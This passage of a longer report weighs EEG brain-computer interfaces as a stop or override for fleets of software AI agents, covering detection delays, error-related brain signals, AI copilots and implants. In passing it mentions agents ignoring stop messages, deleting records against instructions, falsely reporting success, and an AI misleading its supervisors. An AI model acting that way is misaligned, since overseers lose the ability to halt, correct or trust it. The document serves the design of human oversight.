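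The search method from Canal and colleagues could help an operator pick one agent from an ordered list of sixty. At the same error rate, it would take two to three minutes and find the right agent about three times in four. The system would have to show its guesses on a screen without acting on them, because suspending several healthy agents during the search could do real damage. A drone swarm can form the wrong pentagon on the way to the right one with almost no harm.

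### Seeing that something is wrong

The user in the 2016 experiment watched the three robots on a live video feed, and a robot that strays from a formation is easy to spot. A software agent deleting the wrong records may look just like one deleting the right ones, so the operator has to read what it is doing and know what it was supposed to do.

Robotics researchers have a rough formula for how many machines one person can handle, called the fan-out. Neglect time, $N_T$, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, $I_T$, is how long the operator needs to set it up for the next stretch. While the operator deals with one machine, the others can keep working, so

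$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{N_T}{I_T} + 1.$$

A robot that can work alone for a minute and then needs 15 seconds of attention has a fan-out of five. A swarm avoids this limit because one interaction serves the whole group.

If EEG became the normal way to direct agents, the fan-out formula predicts that one person could handle far fewer of them. Suppose each agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs ten seconds of attention with a mouse. One person could handle 61 agents. If each interaction instead took 15 imagined inputs of ten seconds each, one person could handle only five. A rarely used override would not reduce the number this much, because the operator would still do the ordinary work with a mouse.

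Fan-out is a poor guide to safety, though. The neglect time of an agent that works for hours without a prompt seems very long, but the agent may be doing harm for much of it. If an operator spends 30 seconds checking each of sixty agents in turn, every agent gets one check per half hour. Let $C$ be the length of that cycle and $q$ the probability that a check reveals a problem. If the problem starts at a random moment, the average delay before the operator notices is

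$$C\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

With perfect checks, the delay is 15 minutes. If each check has only a 50% chance of revealing the problem, the delay is 45 minutes, and an agent that acts every five seconds will have taken 540 actions. Compared with these delays, it hardly matters whether the stop command takes one second or twenty. This favours slow EEG decoders, but it also means that making them much faster would prevent very little additional harm.

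Two incidents described earlier are consistent with this. Summer Yue, watching one agent post its commands in a chat, noticed the deletions within minutes, while people at OpenAI apparently missed warning signs for more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. An automatic monitor can considerably shorten the delay in noticing, but an operator who receives an alert on a screen can also click a stop button beside it.

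### Time to try again

The robots in the 2022 experiment waited in formation until the next input. If the decoder made a mistake, the user could see the result and correct it, and nothing got worse in the meantime. This is a large part of why a 21.8% error rate was good enough.

Not every physical swarm can safely wait for a slow command. The best imagery switch described earlier needed an average of 21.6 seconds. In that time, a ground robot moving at 0.2 metres a second travels about 4 metres, but a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels more than 200. Repeating a command is therefore reasonable with the ground robot but dangerous with the drone.

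Many software agents are more like the fast drone. A fleet that takes 12 actions a second would take roughly 1,600 to 2,200 in the two to three minutes needed to choose a formation. An operator who has to repeat a command needs the damage done in the meantime to be small or reversible. Whether it is depends more on the kind of work the agents are doing than on the number of actions, since a single payment may do more harm than a thousand web searches.

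### A safe place to stop

A quadcopter can hover, so if the decoder stops it by mistake, it uses some battery and then carries on. The system can therefore tolerate many false activations. Hovering is not always safe, because batteries run out and a drone may be blocking someone's path, and fixed-wing drones cannot hover at all. Still, for many robots, staying put is a sensible default when the decoder is unsure.

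In two of the Korea University experiments, hovering was a formation that volunteers had to picture, so the decoder would output "hover" only if it recognised that picture. None of the experiments made hovering the default when no other command was clear, as a practical system should.

Software agents have no equivalent of a drone's hovering unless engineers build one. Within one database, engineers can use a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, so an agent interrupted halfway leaves the data as it was. But a freight booking may involve a carrier, a supplier and a bank, each with its own systems, and no single transaction covers all three. The agents would need a plan for each kind of task, such as cancelling the part already done or finishing the current booking before pausing. Such plans are worth building for any override, and they would also make an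 accidental click less harmful.

### Commands that machines cannot ignore

In the 2016 experiment, an external computer calculated the robots' motor speeds and radioed them to the robots 30 times a second. The robots did not interpret a request to gather, and they had no plans of their own to resume afterwards. A lost radio link could still block a command, but nothing in a robot would work around the command.

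An agent chooses its own next step, and the OpenClaw incident showed that a stop message can reach the software and have no effect. The fifth premise would largely hold for software too if something outside the agents, such as the gateway described earlier, enforced the stop. But a keyboard can trigger that mechanism just as well as a brain signal can.

### What a brain signal adds

Suresh and Schwager argue that joysticks offer only a few kinds of movement, and that a brain interface might eventually let people shape a swarm more freely. But in their own system, the brain signal only chose between two states, which a single switch could also have done.

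Canal and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because their method works with any input that has two options. They also had 150 people online order pairs of shapes by pointing and clicking, with an average accuracy of 95.8%. By the earlier formula for two commands, each input carries at most about 0.75 bits with clicking and 0.24 with imagery. Choosing among 60 formations takes 5.9 bits, so a nearly certain choice would take an average of at least 8 clicks or 24 imagined movements. Each click would also be several seconds faster than an imagined movement. The online participants were not steering a swarm, so their error rate might rise in practice, but the gap is large enough that even this design works better without the EEG for anyone who can use a mouse.

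### Who would benefit from a hands-free override

An EEG override makes the most sense for a person who has no good alternative. Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) describes a startup that is building a portable BCI for people whose hands, eyes or voice are already occupied. A technician holding a cable in both hands while talking on the radio might want a way to stop a machine without using hands or voice.

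But EEG is also harder to record from busy people, because using their hands and talking both disturb the signal, while neither interferes with a foot pedal. An EEG override would be most useful to someone whose hands, feet and voice are all in use, such as a pilot in a difficult landing, but that person should probably not be supervising sixty software agents at the same time.

Some experiments that look hands-free use hands or eyes in ways an operator could not. To record data for the decoder in *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery* (2026), participants pressed the space bar, closed their eyes and pictured a piece of fruit for five seconds. An operator would need to give the command without a key press, and preferably while watching the agents.

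The case for an EEG override is much stronger for people with paralysis. Someone who cannot use a keyboard may rely on software agents for paid work and everyday tasks, and should be able to stop them without asking for help. A decoder that misses one command in five could be better for them than having no override, though it would be a poor replacement for a button.

Even then, imagery read from the scalp is rarely the first thing to try. Many people with severe paralysis can still move their eyes or one small muscle, and an eye tracker or a sensitive switch can turn that movement into a command. The eye signals that steered the 2016 swarm were large enough for a simple threshold to detect.

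For people who can have surgery, an implant may be far better. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who used a speech implant independently every day for two years and works full time. He could presumably stop an agent by saying so through the implant. Its performance is very different from 41.9% on four imagined words, but this is one person's result, and it does not measure how often the system would produce a false "stop" while he was silent.

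That leaves people who cannot control any muscle reliably and who do not have an implant. For them, it would be safer if the agents waited for approval before any action that is hard to undo, rather than continuing unless stopped. A missed command would then leave the agents waiting. A decoder that distinguished "yes" from "no" with the 78.2% accuracy of the 2022 swarm system could collect repeated inputs until one answer led by four. If its errors were independent, it would mistake an intended "no" for a "yes" about once in 170 decisions. Each decision would take around seven inputs, or a little over a minute, which is slow but manageable if the agents ask only a few times a day.

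## Other brain signals and help from AI

Imagined commands may be the wrong signal. A supporter of the proposal could keep the EEG cap but use responses that the brain produces without training, such as the reaction to seeing a mistake. They could also accept a weak signal and have an AI system work out what the operator probably meant.

### The brain's reaction to a mistake

When a person notices an error, their own or a machine's, their EEG changes within about half a second, mostly over the front and centre of the head. This response, called an error-related potential, doesn't require the operator to imagine anything or learn a code.

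Researchers usually explain the response as a gap between what a person expected and what happened. *Neural Correlates of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two such gaps. The reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected. In the usual notation it is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V$ is the value a person expects from a situation, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The state prediction error measures how surprising the new situation is, whether good or bad:

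$$1 - P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $P$ is the probability the person assigned to $s'$ after action $a$. Suppose an operator expects an agent to reroute an order worth $400, and the agent cancels it. The reward prediction error is about −$400. If the operator had given cancellation a 5% probability, the state prediction error is 0.95. If the agent instead reroutes the order through an unexpected port at the same price, only the state prediction error is large.

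*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known use of these signals. A person watched a Baxter industrial robot choose between two objects while a decoder checked the person's EEG in real time for an error-related potential. Because there were only two objects, detecting an error was enough to identify the correct one.

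If the decoder missed the first error signal, the robot carried on with the wrong object and the person's brain often reacted again. The system could not yet read these second reactions in real time. According to MIT News, the university's own news service, team member Stephanie Gil expected accuracy to rise above 90% once it could. That implies the working system was less accurate, and even 90% barely meets the lowest safety level.

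The same group changed the design a year later. *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which EEG detects that the robot has made a mistake, and forearm electrodes pick up a left or right hand gesture that scrolls to the correct target. The researchers credit the muscle signals with the "reliable corrective control". This strongly suggests that, for a healthy operator, muscle signals are a more trustworthy way to send a stop command than EEG.

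### "That's not what I meant"

The most relevant recent work applies error signals to AI that has misunderstood its user. In September 2026 KAIST, a South Korean research university, announced a method called Neural Value Alignment, developed with Microsoft Research Asia. People wore EEG caps while they watched an AI perform tasks. Their brains responded one way when the AI pursued the wrong goal, another way when it pursued the right goal by an unexpected method, and a third way when the goal was wrong and the method was unexpected. The team links the wrong goal to the reward prediction error and the unexpected method to the state prediction error.

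The AI then uses the decoded signal to correct itself. After a "wrong method" signal, it keeps the goal and changes its approach. After a "wrong goal" signal, it searches again for what the person wanted. In simulations, an AI that received both signals adapted faster to a sudden change of goal than an AI that received only one signal or relied on watching the person's behaviour.

This partly solves the problem of redirection, which was hopeless with a menu of four imagined movements. The operator can usefully transmit "right goal, wrong method" without choosing from a list. But the signal doesn't specify what the right goal is, so the AI has to guess again.

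KAIST's announcement gives no accuracy or false-alarm rates, and the team tested the correction step only in simulation. The design also relies on the AI to respond to the signal. An agent that has gone wrong may not correct itself, so an override would need a separate program to pass the signal to the gateway.

### How often an error detector is wrong

The clearest error rates come from electrodes inside the skull. In *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, Weger and colleagues recorded brain activity from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. Ten of them controlled a racing game by making real grasping movements. For two, a second decoder checked for error signals during play and moved the car back after an unwanted lane change.

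This second decoder caught about 75% of the wrong lane changes and flagged 5% of the correct ones, as BCI, Decoded (2026), in *When a brain interface should undo a command*, reports. The newsletter works out when such a checker is worth having. If a share $p$ of actions is wrong, and the checker catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly reverses a share $f$ of the rest, the errors that remain are

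$$p(1-t) + (1-p)f.$$

This is an improvement only if

$$p > \frac{f}{t+f},$$

which is 6.25% for these rates. If 10% of the original actions are wrong, the checker reduces errors to 7%. If only 1% are wrong, it raises them to 5.2%, because there are so many more correct actions to spoil.

A useful fleet of agents is probably in the second situation. Suppose an operator reads one entry in the agents' logs every five seconds, or 5,760 in a shift. If each false alarm stopped the fleet, a 5% false-alarm rate would cause about 288 false stops per shift. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a detector of this quality limited to one false stop every five shifts would catch only about one error in twenty. A scalp EEG detector would probably do worse, since its signal is weaker.

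Error-related potentials also follow the operator's own errors. Someone who mistypes a password or spills coffee may produce a genuine error signal that has nothing to do with the agents. Researchers call this kind of confusion the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold, even when he didn't mean to.

### The operator has to see it happen

A decoder finds an error-related potential by examining the EEG just after a known event. That event was the robot revealing its choice in the Baxter experiment and a lane change in the racing game. Weger and colleagues left out commands that the game had missed because they could not tell when the error had occurred.

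Many agent failures have no such moment either. An agent may fail to send a warning, or make forty reasonable bookings that together exceed the budget. Even when one action is clearly wrong, the operator has to read a line of text to notice, which could happen one second after the line appears or ten. An eye tracker could narrow the range by recording when the operator read each line, but it couldn't determine when they understood it.

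With sixty agents, the operator will also miss most errors. The operator's brain won't react to a deletion on a screen they aren't looking at, and an agent's false report of success produces no error signal in a person who believes it. Imagined commands at least let the operator act on a suspicion or a supplier's complaint.

In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, sixteen people moved a cursor that sometimes veered off at an angle, and the decoder's output varied with the size of the deviation. This could help a system ignore trivial errors, though how odd an agent's action looks on the screen may have little to do with the harm it does. The decoders also transferred well across three sessions, which is encouraging given the large day-to-day changes in motor imagery.

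Error signals are better suited to tasks where a false alarm does little harm. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (Zhou, Menassa and Kamat, 2025) proposes using brain signals from people supervising self-driving cars to mark rare events for later study. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) describes training a robot with decoded error signals as feedback. An agent operator's EEG could likewise mark suspicious log entries, and a colleague could check 288 of them in an hour or two. That would be useful oversight, but the check would come long after an emergency.

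### A head start on the brake pedal

Driving studies offer the best argument that EEG could save time. In 2011 Haufe and colleagues had people in a driving simulator follow a car that sometimes braked hard. By combining EEG with muscle signals, they could detect the intention to brake about 130 milliseconds earlier than from the pedal alone. At 100 km/h a car travels 3.6 metres in that time, which can be enough to avoid a collision. The group repeated the experiment in 2014 in a real car on a closed test track, with similar results.

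de Boer, in *Robots Read Brain Signals and Stop Mistakes in Real Time*, reports an even longer lead from Oklahoma State University, where an EEG system detected reactions to a robot's mistakes 300 milliseconds before a physical response.

These systems are much faster than imagery because they detect a reaction to something the person has just seen. The driver also presses the brake pedal, so EEG only lets the car start braking earlier. If the EEG failed, the driver would still stop.

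A similar arrangement is possible for agents. The system could freeze the fleet for one second whenever the EEG suggested an urgent reaction, then release it unless the operator pressed the stop button. If the agents could safely wait a second, even 360 false alarms in a shift would delay them by only six minutes in total. The gain would be tiny, though, because a fleet that takes 12 actions a second takes only one or two in 130 milliseconds and three or four in 300. Operators usually take far longer than that to notice the problem.

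### Looking at a stop symbol

Flickering and flashing targets are the most dependable way to give a deliberate command through EEG. In the OpenBMI study, about one person in ten failed with these targets, while about half failed with motor imagery.

The advantage comes from timing. The system controls the flicker, so the decoder only has to look for a rhythm at a frequency that the engineers chose. With flashes, it has a record of when each one occurred, so it can average the responses, which is hard to do with imagery. After $n$ flashes, the separation between "attending" and "not attending" grows from $d$ to about

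$$d\sqrt{n}.$$

If one flash gives $d = 1$, a decoder is right 69% of the time. Nine flashes raise $d$ to 3 and accuracy to 93%, and they take under two seconds at five flashes a second. Nine attempts at imagery would take 36 seconds, and the operator would have to start each one separately.

Some recent systems connect these displays to language models. Chen and colleagues describe a speller in which people write by looking at flickering symbols. An AI agent then changes the available symbols and tasks to suit what they have written, whereas an override would need only one symbol.

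An operator who can look at a flickering symbol can usually press a key instead, and one who can't can often use an eye tracker. An eye tracker needs no electrode gel or flicker, and it can be set to respond only after the person has looked at the button for a full second. Having a flickering symbol in view for eight hours would also be tiring, and some flicker frequencies can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

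Unlike an eye tracker, EEG can detect attention to something a person isn't looking at directly, which might help someone who cannot move their eyes reliably. Sounds or taps on the skin can also replace flashes, although the brain's responses to them are often harder to decode.

### An AI copilot

Another way to compensate for a weak signal is to add information from outside the brain. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes how engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this. Their decoder turned EEG into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, while an AI system used a camera to track the movements and nearby objects, infer what the person was trying to do, and help them do it.

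Four people took part, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used the arm to move four blocks to marked positions. All four were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes to move the blocks with the copilot and could not finish without it.

The gain depends on the copilot detecting the possible goals. When an arm drifts towards one of four blocks, the person probably wants that block. "Stop" has no location on the table, so a copilot for an override would have to estimate from the agents' behaviour whether the person was likely to want a stop.

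Bayes' rule makes the consequence clear. With the hit rate $h$ and the false-activation rate $f$ from earlier, after a detection

$$\text{odds of a real stop} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{h}{f}.$$

The decoder with 80% hits and 5% false activations has an $h/f$ of 16, yet only about 0.2% of its detections were genuine. Suppose the copilot finds an agent deleting records against its instructions and estimates a one in ten chance that the operator wants a stop. The same detection is then 64% likely to be genuine, and the override works. If the copilot finds nothing wrong and estimates the chance at one in 100,000, the detection has only about a one in 6,000 chance of being genuine, and the system will ignore a real command.

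So the copilot helps most when it has already recognised the problem, but then it could raise the alarm or pause the agents without any EEG. Like the automatic alert that switches on a decoder, it doesn't help an operator who notices a problem it missed. If the copilot runs on the same model as the agents, it may well miss the same problems they do.

Research on shared control often gives the AI more authority, whereas an override must give it to the human. Phang and Hirata (2025), in *Shared autonomy between human electroencephalography and TD3 deep reinforcement learning*, combined EEG commands with the choices of an AI agent trained by trial and error. The version that could block the human's commands did better than EEG control alone, and giving the AI more authority helped when the decoding was poor. That makes sense when the human and the AI have the same target, but a human using an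 override is by definition opposing what the agents are doing.

The runtime checks by Kim and Parker Jones have a similar difficulty. Kim and Parker Jones report a safety rate of 94–97%, even with decoders that identified only 27–46% of commands correctly. A monitor can reach that rate by holding back doubtful commands, because a robot that does nothing is usually safe. But if the monitor holds back a doubtful stop command to a fleet of agents, the agents continue.

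Language models add a subtler risk when they tidy up decoded speech. Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) warns that they can produce fluent, confident sentences that change what a paralysed patient is trying to say. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that users would have to watch constantly for such mistakes, and answer that the AI should show how confident it is and ask when the input is unclear. This works for writing a letter, but in an emergency each question adds a delay because the user's reply must also be decoded.

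### Keeping the interpreter separate and simple

A defender of copilots can reply that the interpreter could be a short program instead of a large model, with fixed rules that engineers can test exhaustively. It could run on its own computer, with no connection to the agents. It could also be allowed to lower the threshold for a stop on evidence of trouble, but never to raise it on reassuring evidence. An agent that hid its mistakes could then deprive the operator of help, but it couldn't make the override worse than the decoder alone.

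This answers the objection about independence well, and any EEG override should probably follow it. But it doesn't restore the accuracy that made the copilot attractive. When the interpreter detects no problem, the operator has to rely on the decoder alone, which either misses most commands or stops the fleet by mistake throughout the day.

Engineers would also need to check how much of a copilot's success comes from the brain. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) offers a way to do this. It measures, for each decision, how much the prediction improves when a robot's perception system also uses EEG:

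$$G_i = \text{loss without EEG}_i - \text{loss with EEG}_i.$$

The value is positive if the EEG helped and negative if it did harm. Even when the average is positive, the EEG makes some decisions worse. A second measure tests whether the improvement depends on using the EEG from that same decision. For an override, the equivalent test would feed the copilot EEG from a different hour of the shift. If the copilot still stopped the agents just as often and at the same moments, the operator's EEG would be contributing nothing to the override.

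### When the AI gives bad advice

EEG might have a different role if an AI misleads the people supervising it. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a drone surveillance task in virtual reality. People chose between two options in poor light, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. A classifier estimated each person's confidence from their EEG before they responded, and the researchers then combined the results offline into teams of up to eight. The table gives the accuracy of eight-person teams.

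| Method | All trials | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 99.0% | 42.6% |
| EEG only | 91.4% | – | 68.3% |
| EEG and stated confidence | 93.3% | 99.6% | 63.2% |

When the AI was wrong, the majority vote did worse than chance. The same bad advice had pushed everyone in the same direction, so individual mistakes didn't cancel out as they normally do in a vote. Using EEG recovered much of the lost accuracy. Baker and colleagues found that the classifier relied mainly on signals from the visual areas about 270 milliseconds into the trial. They argue that these areas still carried accurate information about the scene after the advice had distorted people's judgement.

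If that explanation is right, it is the most interesting argument for brain signals in AI oversight, since a button can only transmit the operator's mistaken decision. The practical case is weaker, because the EEG-only team was still wrong in almost a third of the misleading trials and the best individual would have scored 82.6%. The averages also imply that EEG alone was right about 96% of the time when the AI was correct, so ignoring people's answers lowered accuracy in those trials.

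The decisions in this task were also much easier to decode than an override would be, because every trial contained one decision at a known time. A company worried about misleading advice could first try a cheaper measure, such as having operators record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

### Electrodes inside the skull

Implants can decode some of the commands that scalp electrodes can't. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) recorded from four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex. When they imagined saying sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got up to 74% of the words right. The best result from the careful EEG studies described earlier was 31.5% accuracy with five phrases, and the signal may have come from facial muscles.

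The implants also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been told to produce, such as numbers while they were counting. The researchers therefore tested an imagined password that switched the decoder on, and the system recognised it more than 98% of the time. An override could use a password in the same way to separate commands from the operator's ordinary thoughts. A miss rate just under 2% would meet the lowest safety level, but it doesn't include errors in recognising the stop command that follows the password.

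Researchers have already used a brain implant to send a stop command in a vehicle simulation. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) worked with a person in California who has paralysis in all four limbs. This person steered a real car on a test site in Michigan by moving a cursor with brain signals. The researchers tested the final version of the system in simulated traffic, where an imagined click brought the simulated car to a full stop.

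Wilson, Stein and colleagues explain in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that implants need frequent recalibration because neural activity changes over time. Their method recalibrates a cursor decoder without asking the user to stop and perform set tasks, which would help keep an override available through a shift. Scar tissue around the electrodes can also weaken the signal over the years.

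The larger obstacle is the surgery, which can cause infection or bleeding in the brain. UCLA Samueli judges that its risks and costs still outweigh the benefits. It also notes that implants remain limited to small pilot trials more than two decades after the first demonstrations. A person with paralysis may reasonably accept those risks to speak or use a computer again, and once the implant is in place, using it to stop software agents adds no surgical risk. But no employer could reasonably ask a healthy operator to have brain surgery for this purpose, since the operator can already stop the agents with a button.
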